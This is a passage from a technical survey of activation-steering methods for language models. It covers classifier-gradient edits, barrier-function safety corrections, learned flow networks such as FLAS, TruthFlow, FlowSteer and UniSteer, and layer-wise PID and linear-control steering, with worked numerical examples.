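To get a direction that varies with the activation, Zhao and colleagues run logistic regression on polynomial features, which include products of pairs of entries, like xy in the toy example. An activation with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million such products, so they use Polynomial Count Sketch, which mixes the entries at random to produce a fixed number of features that approximate the full set. They scale each activation to length 1, compute 8,000 features φ(h) of degree 2, and fit q(h) = w·φ(h) +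 b by standard logistic regression, without training a neural network.

At run time, the velocity is the gradient divided by its own length:

v(h) = ∇q(h)/‖∇q(h)‖.

The edit takes ten Euler steps of length T/10 along this field at each new token. How far the activation moves therefore depends only on T, whereas in K-Steering it depends on both α and the classifier.

### When the score is certain to rise

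Zhao and colleagues prove that their learned score q rises along the path. When an activation moves continuously with velocity v, its score changes at the rate ∇q·v. If v is the normalised gradient, this rate equals ‖∇q‖, which is positive wherever the gradient is not zero. They also tracked the score for 100 activations from bad examples and found that it increased throughout.

Zhao and colleagues connect this result to barrier functions, a tool from control theory for keeping a machine such as a robot within safe limits. A barrier function is zero or positive inside the region where the system should stay and negative outside it. If the function rises along every path, an activation inside the region cannot leave. Subtracting a threshold from any scoring function makes it a barrier function. They add that every path will eventually enter the region, but a rising score alone does not ensure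 this, because the score can level off below the threshold. The edit also stops at T whether or not the activation has entered the region.

The proof concerns continuous motion, and finite steps can lower the score. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most M per unit of distance, then one step of size s along the plain gradient gives

q(h + s∇q(h)) ≥ q(h) + s‖∇q(h)‖²(1 − sM/2),

so the score is certain to rise only if s is below 2/M. For example, the field 2 − h from the previous section is the gradient of q(h) = −½(2 − h)², for which M = 1 and the limit is 2. The step size of 3 that made the activation diverge there also lowers its score, from −2 to −8, −32 and −128, although every step follows the exact gradient.

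Normalised steps overshoot a peak because their length stays the same even where the gradient is small. With steps of length 0.75 from h = 0, the activation reaches 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25, then alternates between 1.5 and 2.25 without settling at the peak, h = 2. ReLU scorers have no finite M because their gradient jumps at the boundaries between regions, so no single step size is safe everywhere.

The guarantee also does not cover the model's behaviour. The proof requires only a learned score with a nonzero gradient, so it would also hold for a scorer trained on randomly shuffled labels.

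### Climbing into the scorer's errors

A scorer is reliable at best near the activations it was trained on. Following its gradient moves an activation in the direction that raises the score fastest, even if that direction is unrelated to the behaviour. If good answers in the training set happen to be longer, part of the gradient may point towards length. After a few steps, the activation may be unlike any that the model produces without editing, and the scorer will have had no training data like it.

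This problem has existed since the method was introduced. Dathathri and colleagues warn that, left unchecked, their updates quickly produce "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples", meaning inputs that score highly without having the property the score is supposed to measure. Kong and colleagues call the problem reward overoptimisation. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it oversteering when edits push activations away from those that occur naturally, and say that optimising against an imperfect evaluator can make this worse.

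Repeating the edit step makes the edit more likely to reach activations that the model scores incorrectly, even when the total amount of editing stays the same, because repeated steps follow the score more closely.

Another source of error is that the scorer rates activations from token positions that were missing from its training set. Oozeer and colleagues train their classifier on activations from the final position of a text and then edit all positions. Zhao and colleagues train on the last token of complete answers and then edit the activations at every new token, most of which come before the end of the answer.

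The toy example illustrates how different safeguards work. All four training activations have entries and scores of 1 or −1, but xy keeps growing outside that range. The table continues the edit from (2, −1), with an initial step size of 0.5 in each case.

| Rule | Activation after ten steps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (28.8, 28.8) | 831 |
| Gradient scaled to length 1 | (3.5, 3.3) | 11.6 |
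| Plain gradient, step size halved each time | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.2 |
| Plain gradient, stopping when the score reaches 1 | (1.5, 0.75), after two steps | 1.1 |

With the plain gradient, the steps grow as the activation moves away from the data, because the score gets steeper. Normalisation, as in ODESteer, keeps the steps from growing but lets the activation travel any distance if the horizon is long enough. Step decay, as in K-Steering, limits the sum of the step sizes, so here even infinitely many steps would end close to (1.63, 0.76). But the limit depends on α and γ, not on where the training data lies, and a large α can take the activation far outside the data on the first step, before any decay. The threshold is the only rule in the table that uses the score itself.

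RE-Control has no separate safeguard at run time. Kong and colleagues' objective subtracts a penalty proportional to ‖u‖² from the expected reward, but they leave this penalty out of the update and instead regularise u by keeping α and the number of applications, n, small.

Another approach limits how much the edit changes the model's output, rather than the size of the edit itself. Dathathri and colleagues add a term to the gradient that keeps the edited next-token probabilities close to the unedited ones, as measured by the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions. They also sample the next token from a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions, with a weight of 0.8 to 0.95 on the edited one. This makes tokens that are very unlikely under the unedited model less probable, but doesn't rule them out. For example, if a token has a probability of 0.5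 under the edited model and one in a million under the unedited model, a weight of 0.9 gives it 0.13 before rescaling.

Entesari and colleagues develop the first of these ideas. They edit the activation just before the final scores, as RE-Control does, but train no scorer on activations. They sample several answers to the current prompt, rate each with an external evaluator, and estimate from the ratings how the edit u at each position should change. Each update is

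u ← u + η(g − λFu),

where η is the step size, g the estimated reward gradient, λ the weight of the penalty, and F a matrix that measures how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to each direction. The penalty behind the last term, ½u·Fu, is half the variance of the changes in the token scores, weighted by the unedited probabilities. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5. Raising both scores by 1 changes no probability and costs nothing, whereas raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 costs 0.5. The true KL divergence in the second case is 0.33, because the formula is accurate only for small edits, as Entesari and colleagues note. Any such penalty limits how far the output can move, but within that limit the edit can still exploit a faulty evaluator.

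### Correcting only below a threshold

All the edits described so far change every activation they are applied to, even those that already have a high score. BarrierSteer, which Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) present in *Barrier Steering* as a way to prevent unsafe answers, changes an activation only if it violates a learned safety constraint.

The constraints are barrier functions b₁, …, b_K, with K = 4 by default. Each is a five-layer network that returns one number for an activation. Training penalises any barrier that is negative for a safe activation. For an unsafe activation, it penalises the smallest of the barriers if that is above −ε, where ε is a safety margin. A safe activation must therefore satisfy all the barriers, while an unsafe one has to violate only one, which leaves each barrier free to specialise in a different kind of harm. To handle them together, Tran and colleagues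 merge them into a single smooth function,

B(h) = −(1/κ)·ln(e^{−κb₁(h)} + … + e^{−κb_K(h)}),

which is never above the smallest barrier. If B is at least zero, so is every b. With four barriers and κ = 100, B is at most 0.014 below the smallest one.

At each token t the method evaluates the barriers on the current activation h_t. If none is negative, the model continues unedited. Otherwise the method looks at how the activation has moved since the previous token, m = h_t − h_{t−1}, and finds the smallest change to that movement that makes B rise fast enough. With g = ∇B(h_t), the solution is

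h_t' = h_t + λg, where λ = max(0, −(g·m + αB(h_t))/‖g‖²).

Suppose B is linear and has fallen from −1 at the previous token to −2 at this one. The correction must cancel the fall and then make up a fraction α of the current shortfall of 2. With α = 0.01, the value in Tran and colleagues' main experiments, B ends at −0.98, so the activation is still in the unsafe region and recovers gradually over many tokens. With α = 1, B ends at 1.

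The formula gives each correction directly, so BarrierSteer edits the activation at each token at most once. SaP, an earlier method that Tran and colleagues use as their closest comparison, also corrects only activations that violate learned constraints, but its constraints are linear and it finds each correction by gradient descent.

The threshold limits the damage a faulty scorer can do, because errors in the score have no effect on activations scored safely above zero. But a dangerous activation that the barriers misclassify as safe gets no correction. Tran and colleagues prove that the correction satisfies the condition on B. They also prove that, under a simplified model of how activations change from token to token, this keeps safe activations safe and shrinks violations. They state that the guarantee depends on the learned barriers capturing what is actually unsafe, and that it covers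 activations but provides no worst-case guarantee for the generated text.

### How much data the scorers need

The methods differ widely in how many examples they use and in what provides the labels.

| Source | Training examples | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dathathri and colleagues | None for a word list; labelled texts for a classifier | Chosen topic or sentiment |
| Kong and colleagues | 349,000 prompts for one dataset, with sampled answers | Reward model |
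| Oozeer and colleagues | 978 prompts for debating styles, 1,184 for tones | Style requested in the prompt |
| Zhao and colleagues | 10,000 answer pairs for helpfulness, 10,000 texts for toxicity, about 2,400 question-answer pairs for truthfulness | Existing datasets |
| Tran and colleagues | 320 harmful behaviours under nine kinds of attack | Safety classifier |

The figure for RE-Control comes from *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025), which describes the need to store and train on so much data as a drawback of the method. A value function has a harder task than a tone classifier because it must predict an answer's final reward when the answer is only partly written. Training it requires activations from every stage of many answers, along with their final rewards.

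The comparison changes if we count activations instead of prompts, because Zhao and colleagues take one activation from each text, while Tran and colleagues take one from every token. Tran and colleagues' 320 behaviours therefore yield about 2.75 million activations for each model. These activations are far from independent, since neighbouring tokens in an answer have much in common. Each token also gets the label of the whole answer, so if an answer begins with a harmless sentence and becomes dangerous later, the barriers are trained to treat the first sentence's activations as unsafe too.

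## Training a network to carry out the edit

If a network outputs the displacement directly, the edit needs no score or gradient at run time. The hard part is then training, which has to define a good displacement for every activation. An early solution came from image generation, where ordinary image editing can produce the target result.

### One small edit, applied again and again

In *On the "Steerability" of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019) worked with generators that turn a latent code z, a list of random numbers, into a picture G(z). They kept the generator's weights fixed and looked for changes to z that alter the picture in a chosen way, such as zooming in on a dog. This edits the generator's input rather than the activations of a middle layer, but their training method applies just as well to activations.

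They trained a small network, f(z) = z + NN(z), to produce one slight change of size ε. NN has two layers. For larger changes, they applied f repeatedly. Training picks a random code z and a random number n, and reduces

‖G(fⁿ(z)) − edit(G(z), nε)‖,

the distance between the picture after n applications and the original picture edited n times as much. For a zoom, the edit function crops the middle of the picture and enlarges it, so the training needs no human labels. When an edit leaves part of the picture blank, as a sideways shift does, the loss ignores that part and the generator has to fill it in.

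Training applies f a random number of times, n, because f has to work on its own output. If n were always 1, the network would train only on unedited codes, and small errors could build up once it received edited ones. Jahanian and colleagues also rescaled z after each application, trained a separate network for the opposite direction, and chose ε so that four or five applications covered the full range of the edit.

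A simpler design would use one network F and a freely chosen strength α, with z + αF(z) as the edited code. Jahanian and colleagues give a short proof that this fails. Zooming in twice by the same amount gives the same picture as one zoom of twice the size, so training pushes the network towards

z + 2αF(z) = z₁ + αF(z₁), where z₁ = z + αF(z).

Substituting for z₁ on the right and cancelling leaves F(z) = F(z₁), so the network must give the same output before and after a step for every α. The paper concludes that F becomes a fixed vector, whatever its input.

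The algebra shows only that F is constant along each path. A path therefore can't bend or change speed, but different paths can have different directions or speeds. For example, F(x, y) = (y, 0) moves a point sideways at a speed equal to its height. The height never changes, so two steps of α always equal one step of 2α, even though F depends on its input. The proof also assumes that the network meets its target exactly and that two codes that produce the same picture are the same code.

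Repeating a fixed small step avoids the problem because later displacements can differ from the first. A continuous strength setting is also possible if it doesn't just multiply the displacement, as with the learned curve in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

### FLAS: a velocity field that takes a written concept

Jin and colleagues call their method Flow-based Activation Steering (FLAS). A single network handles thousands of behaviours, and the user selects a behaviour by describing it in a short phrase, c. The velocity in their update also depends on this phrase, so it becomes v(h_k, kT/N, c), where N is 3 by default.

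The network that computes v resembles a single transformer layer with an extra attention step. At each application it does the following:

1. It converts the clock reading kT/N into sine and cosine values at 64 frequencies, passes them through a small network, and adds the result to the activation at every position. This allows early and late steps to move the same activation in different directions.
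2. In a cross-attention step, each activation collects information from the concept description. A frozen copy of the base model's token embedding and first two layers has already turned that description into vectors. This step is the only way for the concept to influence the edit.
3. A self-attention step lets the displacement depend on the earlier text. Most of the scoring functions in the previous section look at one activation at a time.
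4. A feedforward step follows, as in an ordinary layer.

The velocity is the block's output minus its input. The network computes the description's keys and values once and reuses them for all three steps and every new token, because the description stays the same.

Jin and colleagues copy the block's starting weights from the base model's own layer. They multiply the contribution of each attention or feedforward step by adjustable gates that start at 0.1, and they set the time signal to zero at the start. The untrained edit therefore hardly changes the activation, so the model still writes normally when training begins. The block has 97.6 million trainable weights for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 255 million for the 9-billion-parameter one.

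#### What the training rewards

Each training example consists of a prompt, a concept and an answer that shows the concept. The prompt might ask for a pasta recipe, for instance, with "sailing terms" as the concept and a recipe full of sailing terms as the answer. The frozen base model runs up to layer 20, the network takes its three steps, and the remaining layers compute how probable each token of the desired answer is. The loss is the usual one for language models,

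L_LM = −Σ log p(next token of the desired answer),

and its gradient passes back through the upper layers and all three steps, but changes only the new block.

Unlike a difference of means or a classifier, this loss doesn't require examples in which the behaviour is absent. It also doesn't specify a target activation, so any displacement that makes the desired answer likely is acceptable.

Training also uses the same three Euler steps as the finished edit, so the network learns velocities that produce a useful edit in three large steps. It does not have to approximate a smooth path that a solver then follows imperfectly. However, changing the number of steps afterwards produces an edit the network was not trained to perform.

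Jin and colleagues draw the horizon T at random between 0.5 and 2 for each training example, which lets users adjust T to set the strength of the edit. If T were fixed, the network would learn velocities only at the clock times and activations reached with that T, and a user who doubled it would be running the network on inputs it wasn't trained on.

However, the loss does not reward a stronger effect at a larger T, since the desired answer is the same for every horizon. The network could even counteract a larger T by producing smaller velocities. Its time input is always 0 at the first step, but it is T/3 at the second, which reveals T. Whether a longer horizon strengthens the behaviour therefore has to be measured.

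#### Keeping the concepts apart

Early in training, the language-modelling loss, L_LM, gives only a weak signal about how concepts differ, and the network can learn the same direction for all of them. To prevent this, Jin and colleagues add a penalty, L_div. For each example in a training batch, they average the velocities of the last step over all token positions. They then compute the cosine similarity between the averages for every pair of different concepts, and L_div is the mean of these similarities. The full loss is L_LM + 0.1·L_div.

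A little algebra shows what this penalises. Suppose a batch contains m different concepts, and let u₁, …, u_m be their average velocities scaled to length 1. Then

L_div = (‖u₁ + … + u_m‖² − m)/(m(m − 1)).

The penalty depends only on the length of the sum, so it removes any direction the concepts have in common but does not separate every pair. For example, if two concepts point east and two point west, the sum is zero and the penalty is at its minimum of −1/3, although each concept shares its direction with another. The language-modelling loss has to separate the concepts within each pair. In a batch of 32 different concepts, the minimum is about −0.03, so the penalty requires little more than that the directions be unrelated on average.

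The penalty applies only to the last step, so the earlier steps can share a direction without increasing it. This fits the paths described earlier, which start out together and then bend towards separate regions.

The finished edit also varies across token positions. Jin and colleagues compared the total displacements at different positions and found an average cosine similarity of 0.29. A steering vector, which moves the activations at every position in the same direction, would give a similarity of 1.

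### Learning a flow from one set of activations to another

FLAS learns from the text that the edited model would produce. Several other methods learn from recorded activations through flow matching, a technique from image generation. It takes a starting point x₀, an endpoint x₁ and a random time t between 0 and 1, and computes the point

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁

on the line between them. The network receives x_t and t, and training reduces the squared difference between its output and x₁ − x₀.

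The network's input does not identify which line a point came from, so where lines cross, the network learns an average velocity. Suppose one training pair runs from (0, 0) to (2, 2) and another from (0, 2) to (2, 0). Both lines pass through (1, 1) at t = 0.5, with velocities (2, 2) and (2, −2), which average to (2, 0). With many examples scattered around these two, the learned paths bend away from the crossing, and an activation that starts near (0, 0) ends near (2, 0) instead of (2, 2). Flow matching reproduces the overall distribution of endpoints but does not necessarily preserve the pairs.

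#### TruthFlow

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) use flow matching in *TruthFlow* to make answers more truthful. They observed that the direction from false answers to true ones varies between questions and sometimes opposes the overall trend, so they wanted a separate correction for each question.

The flow starts at the activation of the question's last token and ends at a correction vector, which is the average activation over a correct answer's tokens minus the average over an incorrect answer's tokens. Because this vector is a difference between activations, the points along the path are not edited versions of the original activation.

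At run time, the method takes 16 steps along this path. Each step uses the midpoint rule, which moves halfway, recomputes the velocity there and uses that velocity for the whole step. This requires two runs of the network per step, or 32 in total. Wang and colleagues then keep only the part of the result that lies along the 10 to 20 main directions of the training corrections, to remove details specific to one question. They multiply this vector by a strength α and add it once to the activation at every position in the question and the answer.

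Jin and colleagues list TruthFlow among the multi-step methods, but it uses the steps only to compute the vector, which it then applies once to each activation. More solver steps would make the vector more accurate but would not make the edit stronger.

TruthFlow also needs each question to receive its own correction, which flow matching does not guarantee. The training set has 408 questions. With so few lines in a space of thousands of dimensions, crossings are probably rare, so the network may well learn the pairing for those questions. How well the pairing extends to new questions has to be tested.

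#### FlowSteer

*Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (Li, Bergner and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSteer, which shortens the written reasoning of models that think at length before answering. Here the path runs from one set of activations to another. The starting set comes from reasoning steps in which the model reflects or changes course, and the target set from steps in which it carries out the work. FlowSteer edits activations only at the blank lines between reasoning steps.

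These activations don't come in natural pairs, so Li and colleagues match them within each training batch to keep the total squared distance small. In the toy example, this would pair (0, 0) with (2, 0) and (0, 2) with (2, 2). The total falls from 16 to 8, and the lines between paired points no longer cross.

Some entries of an activation are orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and under a squared loss they dominate the training. Li and colleagues therefore rescale each entry by its median and interquartile range, which outliers barely affect, and switch to the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for errors above 1. For an error of 100, the Huber loss is 99.5, while half the squared error is 5,000. Without either measure, the edited model wrote random text until it ran out of tokens.

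The method rescales the starting and target sets separately, which removes their differences in median and spread before the data reaches the network. The conversion back to an ordinary activation has to restore these differences. It does this by scaling and shifting each entry, much like the affine maps discussed earlier.

The other difficulty is that the two sets lie close together. Matching nearby points produces many pairs with almost no distance between them, so the network learns very low speeds in the region where the sets overlap, and activations that start there get stuck. To move them on, FlowSteer adds a guidance vector,

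g = ∇log p₁(h) − ∇log p₀(h),

where p₁ and p₀ are bell-shaped approximations to the target and starting distributions. This is the gradient of the log-density ratio from the previous section, with formulas in place of a trained classifier. The velocity becomes

v + ηg − (v·ĝ)ĝ,

where ĝ is g scaled to length 1 and η sets the strength.

As written, the last term of FlowSteer's formula removes all of the network's motion along ĝ, and ηg takes its place. The speed in the guidance direction therefore comes entirely from the bell-shaped approximations, and the network controls only the motion perpendicular to ĝ, so FlowSteer is partly a scoring-function edit. Li and colleagues instead describe the guidance as fading where the network's own velocity is large.

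FlowSteer always runs from t = 0 to t = 1. It uses Dopri5, a solver that adjusts its step size to keep the estimated error small, so the number of steps can differ between activations. Users can't set the time interval or the number of steps, so they make the edit stronger by raising η.

### Going partway back and regenerating

*UniSteer* uses flow matching to train the flow mentioned earlier, which turns random noise into activations that fit a text description such as "Be helpful". A separate frozen text model encodes the description, which can include several requirements. The network also receives the layer and the token position.

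Sampling a new activation from noise would discard what the model was computing, so the edit starts from the existing activation and goes only partway back. Write F(s→t; c) for following the flow from time s to time t under description c. With edit strength λ between 0 and 1, the edit has two stages:

h_mid = F(1→1 − λ; source description) applied to h

h' = F(1 − λ→1; target description) applied to h_mid

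With λ = 0.5, the activation moves back to t = 0.5 using a description of its present behaviour, then forward to t = 1 using a description of the desired behaviour. A smaller λ keeps the result closer to the original because less of the activation is regenerated.

The edit comes from the difference between two flows, so if the two descriptions are the same and the solver is exact, the activation returns to where it started. With Euler steps, the return is only approximate. For the earlier field v(h) = 2 − h, a backward step of 0.5 from h = 0 leads to −1. The velocity there is 3 instead of 2, so a forward step of 0.5 leads to 0.5 rather than back to 0.

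UniSteer also uses this round trip to classify activations. It does this once under each candidate label and picks the label with the smallest reconstruction error. An exact solver would recover the activation perfectly under every label, so the classifier depends on the solver's numerical error.

The number of steps varies widely. To steer towards a single written concept, the method divides the whole path into 50 steps and goes back 30 of them, to t = 0.4. For prompts with many simultaneous requirements, it divides the path into 10 steps and goes back one. If the forward stage uses the same step size, the first edit takes 60 steps in total and the second takes 2.

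A further setting exaggerates the effect of the description. During training, the network sometimes receives a blank description, so it also learns an unconditional velocity v_∅. In the usual form of this technique, known as classifier-free guidance, the edit follows

v_∅ + w(v_c − v_∅),

where v_c is the velocity under description c. With w = 1 this is just v_c. The researchers behind *UniSteer* searched values of w from 5 to 70, depending on the task, so the edit can extrapolate far beyond the velocities that the network learned.

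### Steps along a sphere

COBRAS, a method by Dalili and colleagues, also takes several steps along a field that depends on the activation, but it computes the field directly from stored examples of desired and undesired behaviour instead of training a neural network.

The method first scales all activations to length 1, which places them on a sphere. The Sinkhorn algorithm, an iterative procedure, then matches undesired examples with desired ones. It gives more weight to pairs separated by a small angle, while keeping the total weight the same for every example in a group. At run time, the field at the current activation is a weighted average of the directions towards desired examples, minus a weighted average of the directions towards undesired ones. The weights depend on both the matching and how close each example is to the current activation.

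If u_k is the direction of the field at step k, scaled to length 1, the update is

x_{k+1} = cos(Δ)·x_k + sin(Δ)·u_k.

Since u_k is at right angles to x_k and cos²(Δ) + sin²(Δ) = 1, the length stays exactly 1. After the last step, the method restores the activation's original length. Dalili and colleagues justify this by measuring activation lengths at the last token in four models, where the standard deviation was only 2.5% to 7.3% of the mean. An edit that made activations much longer would therefore give later layers inputs they rarely receive. They note that a sphere may poorly describe some architectures or layers.

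The angle of each of the K steps is

Δ = (T/K)·s·g·θ₀.

Here θ₀ is the angle between the unedited activation and an axis μ that points from the average undesired example to the average desired one. The factor s = 1/(1 + e^{2κcos θ₀}) reduces the edit for activations that already point towards the desired side, and κ sets how sharp the reduction is. For an activation at right angles to μ, s is ½. With T = 1, g = 1 and K = 5, that activation turns 45 degrees in five steps of 9 degrees. Because s depends on θ₀, the same T turns different activations by different amounts.

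The gate g weakens the edit for prompts unlike the stored examples. COBRAS sets g by comparing how well the stored examples cover the current prompt with how well they cover a reference set of suitable prompts. If the user sets the cutoff at the 90th percentile, a prompt at the 95th percentile of unfamiliarity gets g = 0.5, and a prompt less familiar than every reference prompt gets no edit. COBRAS computes g once, at the last token of the prompt, and keeps it for the whole answer.

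### Trained networks and scoring functions compared

| Method | Training data | Choice of behaviour | Steps on the activation itself | Strength setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAS | Answers that show about 16,000 written concepts | Text description | 3 | T |
| TruthFlow | 408 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer | Truthfulness only | 1 | α |
| FlowSteer | Reasoning on 1,000 to 3,600 maths questions | Concise reasoning only | Chosen by the solver | η |
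| UniSteer | About 270,000 examples with descriptions | Text description | About 2 to 60 | λ and w |
| COBRAS | Desired and undesired examples, no network | One per set of examples | K | T |

A trained network can need less data than a scoring function. TruthFlow uses 408 questions, fewer than most of the scorers in the previous section, and its network trains in two to five seconds. FLAS and UniSteer need far more data, but their training covers many behaviours. To steer towards a new concept with FLAS, a user writes a phrase, whereas a new scoring function needs examples with and without the behaviour. For a single behaviour with a few thousand labelled examples available, ODESteer's logistic regression is much less work.

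The network can be reused across concepts because it takes text as input, not because it outputs a displacement. TruthFlow and FlowSteer also output displacements, but each handles only one task. A scoring function could also take a description as input. K-Steering's classifier is partly reusable, since a user can combine its classes freely, but it cannot handle a class that was absent from its training data.

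A stronger argument for a network like FLAS is that its training runs each edited activation through the rest of the model and measures the effect on the answer. A scorer usually learns only from unedited activations. Networks trained by flow matching learn from points between the two sets of activations, but their training never checks what the model writes afterwards. However, FLAS learns to imitate the answers in its dataset, including any faults they have.

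Scoring functions still have one practical advantage, which is that the program can use each activation's score to decide whether to edit at all and when to stop. A displacement network outputs only a direction and a distance, so any such check requires a separate component, like the gate in COBRAS.

Both kinds of edit are specific to one base model, because another model's activations have different lengths and meanings. Jin and colleagues train a separate block for each model. To move FLAS to Qwen3-4B, they adapted the block to that model's normalisation, activation functions and attention heads, then trained 134 million weights for up to 60,000 steps. They could reuse the written examples, even though the concepts in them originally described features found inside Gemma 2. *UniSteer* also needs a new flow model and newly recorded activations for every language model it edits. A scoring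 function depends just as much on its base model, but replacing a small one takes much less computation.

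## Applying the edit during generation

The same loop can run an edit whether its velocity v comes from a scoring function or a trained network. If the edit sits after layer L, with N applications and horizon T, generation goes as follows:

```
repeat until the answer ends:
    run layers 1 to L on every token not yet processed
    H = activations leaving layer L at the positions to edit
    for k = 0, 1, ..., N-1:
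        H = H + (T/N) * v(H, k*T/N)
    put H back and run the remaining layers
    sample the next token from the scores at the last position
    append it to the text
```

The first forward pass processes the whole prompt. Each later pass processes only the newest token, because the attention layers cache the keys and values of earlier tokens.

The model predicts the first token of its answer from the activation at the last prompt position. A hook that skips the whole prompt cannot affect that token, so an edit meant only for the answer should normally include the last prompt position.

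### Choosing the layer and the positions

An edit at an early layer passes through more of the network, so more layers can use it, but more can also distort or cancel it. Researchers can't determine the best layer from theory, so they usually try several.

The search for the best layer to edit can use a method that takes less compute than the final one. Zhao and colleagues tested an ordinary difference-of-means vector at different layers of each model, found the best layer, and used that same layer for every method they compared. It was layer 15 in Falcon-7B, 16 in Mistral-7B and 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. When they later tested ODESteer at different layers of the Llama model, its best layer was only slightly different.

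Jin and colleagues instead trained FLAS separately for three of the 26 layers in Gemma-2-2B. On a quality scale from 0 to 2, it scored 1.044 at layer 10, 0.946 at layer 15 and 1.015 at layer 20. They conclude that the method is not sensitive to the layer, but the drop at layer 15 was statistically significant. The same layer number also falls at different relative depths in different models. Layer 20 is about 77% of the way through Gemma-2-2B and 56% of the way through Qwen3-4B.

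Editing the prompt's activations changes how later layers represent the question for the whole answer. The edit is computed only once, but it can distort the question. Zhao and colleagues edit only new tokens, while FLAS edits both prompt and answer tokens. FLAS's displacements vary by position, with a mean cosine similarity of only 0.294. They are more alike at neighbouring tokens, and more alike within the prompt or within the answer than between the two. An edit fitted only to prompt tokens may therefore work poorly on answer tokens.

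### How edits build up over an answer

An edit affects later tokens through both attention and the words the model generates. The layers above the edit compute keys and values from the edited activations and store them in the cache, which later tokens attend to.

In the layers up to L, by contrast, the keys and values come from activations that the edit has not yet changed. With a single edited layer, the activation that reaches the edit at any token is therefore the same as the unedited model would compute for the same text. The edit never receives its own earlier output directly, as it does within the inner loop. With several edited layers, the upper edits receive activations that the lower ones have changed, so these activations no longer match those of the unedited model.

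Even a weak edit soon leads to a different text. If the edit has a 2% chance of changing the model's choice at each token, the chance that a 200-token answer contains no change is 0.98²⁰⁰, or under 2%. After the first change, the edited and unedited models continue different texts, and the difference may grow or fade.

An edit can influence the next token directly, including through the cached values it changed, or through the text the edited model has already written. To separate these influences, one can give the unedited model the same text. Any difference between the two models' next-token probabilities then comes from the edit and the changed cached values. Comparing the unedited model's predictions on that text with its predictions on its own answer shows how much the changed text contributes.

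### Constant, fading and gated edits

A constant edit pushes every token in the same direction, which can trap the model in a loop. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* describes this in maths problems. Its steering vectors come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. With one such direction added to Gemma-2-2B at a constant strength of 600, the model wrote "Since Since Since" instead of an answer. The paper therefore weakens the edit with each new token:

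α_t = α/(1 + ωt)^k,

where t counts new tokens from 0, ω sets how quickly the decay begins and k how steep it is. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 at the first token, 119 at the second, 15 at the fifth and 3 at the ninth.

This brief edit had a lasting effect. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the fading edit raised the share of Gemma-2-9B's outputs that contained the correct answer from 22.4% to 52.2%. Adding the word "to" to the prompt gave 51.6%. The edit therefore helped little more than a well-chosen opening word, and most of its influence on the rest of the answer probably came through the text already generated. Steep decay, with k at 3 or 4, worked better than gentle decay. For formatting tasks such as writing everything in lower case, the same paper kept the strength constant, which makes sense because the format applies to every token.

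A repeated edit can fade in the same way if T shrinks with each token while N stays fixed. For FLAS, T eventually falls below 0.5, the shortest horizon used in training, so switching the edit off after a set number of tokens may be safer.

Leaving the edit on all the time is simplest, but it also changes answers that needed no correction. A gate turns the edit on or off depending on the input. COBRAS sets its gate once, at the end of the prompt, which takes little compute but cannot adjust if the answer later changes subject. BarrierSteer checks every token, so it can adjust immediately, but each decision relies on a score for a single activation, so the edit may switch on and off within a sentence. Simpler rules need no classifier. For example, EasySteer, a software framework by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), lets users restrict an edit to particular tokens or positions, or to either the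 prompt or the answer.

### Small corrections at every layer

Applying an edit at many layers can overcorrect. Suppose the mean activations of two groups of examples differ by 1 along some direction at every layer in unedited runs, and each layer passes changes on intact. Adding this difference of means at each of ten layers then moves the activation by 10.

Sequential estimation prevents this overcorrection. It computes the vector for the first layer, applies that edit, measures the gap that remains at the second layer, and continues layer by layer. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches on prompts that tend to draw toxic text. For a method that shifts the mean, sequential estimation reduced toxic continuations from 1.12% to 0.68% on Gemma-2-2B and from 1.78% to 1.21% on Llama-3-8B. For a method that also rescales each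 entry, it made little difference.

#### PID steering

Nguyen and colleagues go further by borrowing the PID controller, which engineers use to hold a machine at a set temperature or speed. Let r_k be the average gap at layer k between activations from desired examples and edited activations from undesired ones. The vector added there is

u_k = K_P·r_k + K_I·(r_0 + … + r_{k−1}) + K_D·(r_k − r_{k−1}).

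The first term depends on the present gap, the second on the sum of the gaps at earlier layers, and the third on the latest change in the gap. If the gap has gone from 4 to 3 to 2, with K_P = 1, K_I = 0.1 and K_D = 0.05, the next correction is 2 + 0.7 − 0.05 = 2.65.

Proportional corrections alone can leave a lasting gap between the activation and its target. Suppose each correction removes half the gap, and each layer then adds 1 to it. The gap settles at 2, because each correction removes 1 and the next layer adds it back. The second term, a running sum of the gaps, keeps growing until it cancels the layer's contribution, so the gap can shrink to zero. But the sum can also push the activation past the target, and the third term reduces this overshoot.

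The argument holds only if the model has enough layers for the gap to settle. Nguyen and colleagues demonstrate it on a randomly initialised model with 150 layers and on a pretrained Qwen2.5-3B. In the toxicity test, the full controller reduced the rate from 0.68% to 0.51% on Gemma-2-2B and from 1.21% to 0.72% on Llama-3-8B. The standard deviations were between 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points, so the extra gain is modest and uncertain.

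PID steering has been described as closed-loop, meaning that it measures errors and responds to them. But it measures average errors on training examples and computes all its vectors before generation starts, so an unusual prompt gets the same corrections as any other. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) therefore calls it "effectively" open-loop.

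#### Linear optimal control

Their own method, Activation-LQR, measures the activation during generation. At layer k, a direction v_k of length 1 represents the wanted behaviour, and v_k·h_k measures how strongly the current activation shows it. The target β_k is a chosen strength λ times the distance between the two group means at that layer. The correction is

u_k = (β_k − v_k·h_k)·K_k·v_k.

If the target is 5 and the measured value is 3, the first factor is 2. If the measured value is 6, the factor is −1, so the method pushes back an activation that has exceeded the target. The method applies these corrections at the last token position in every layer and repeats them for each new token.

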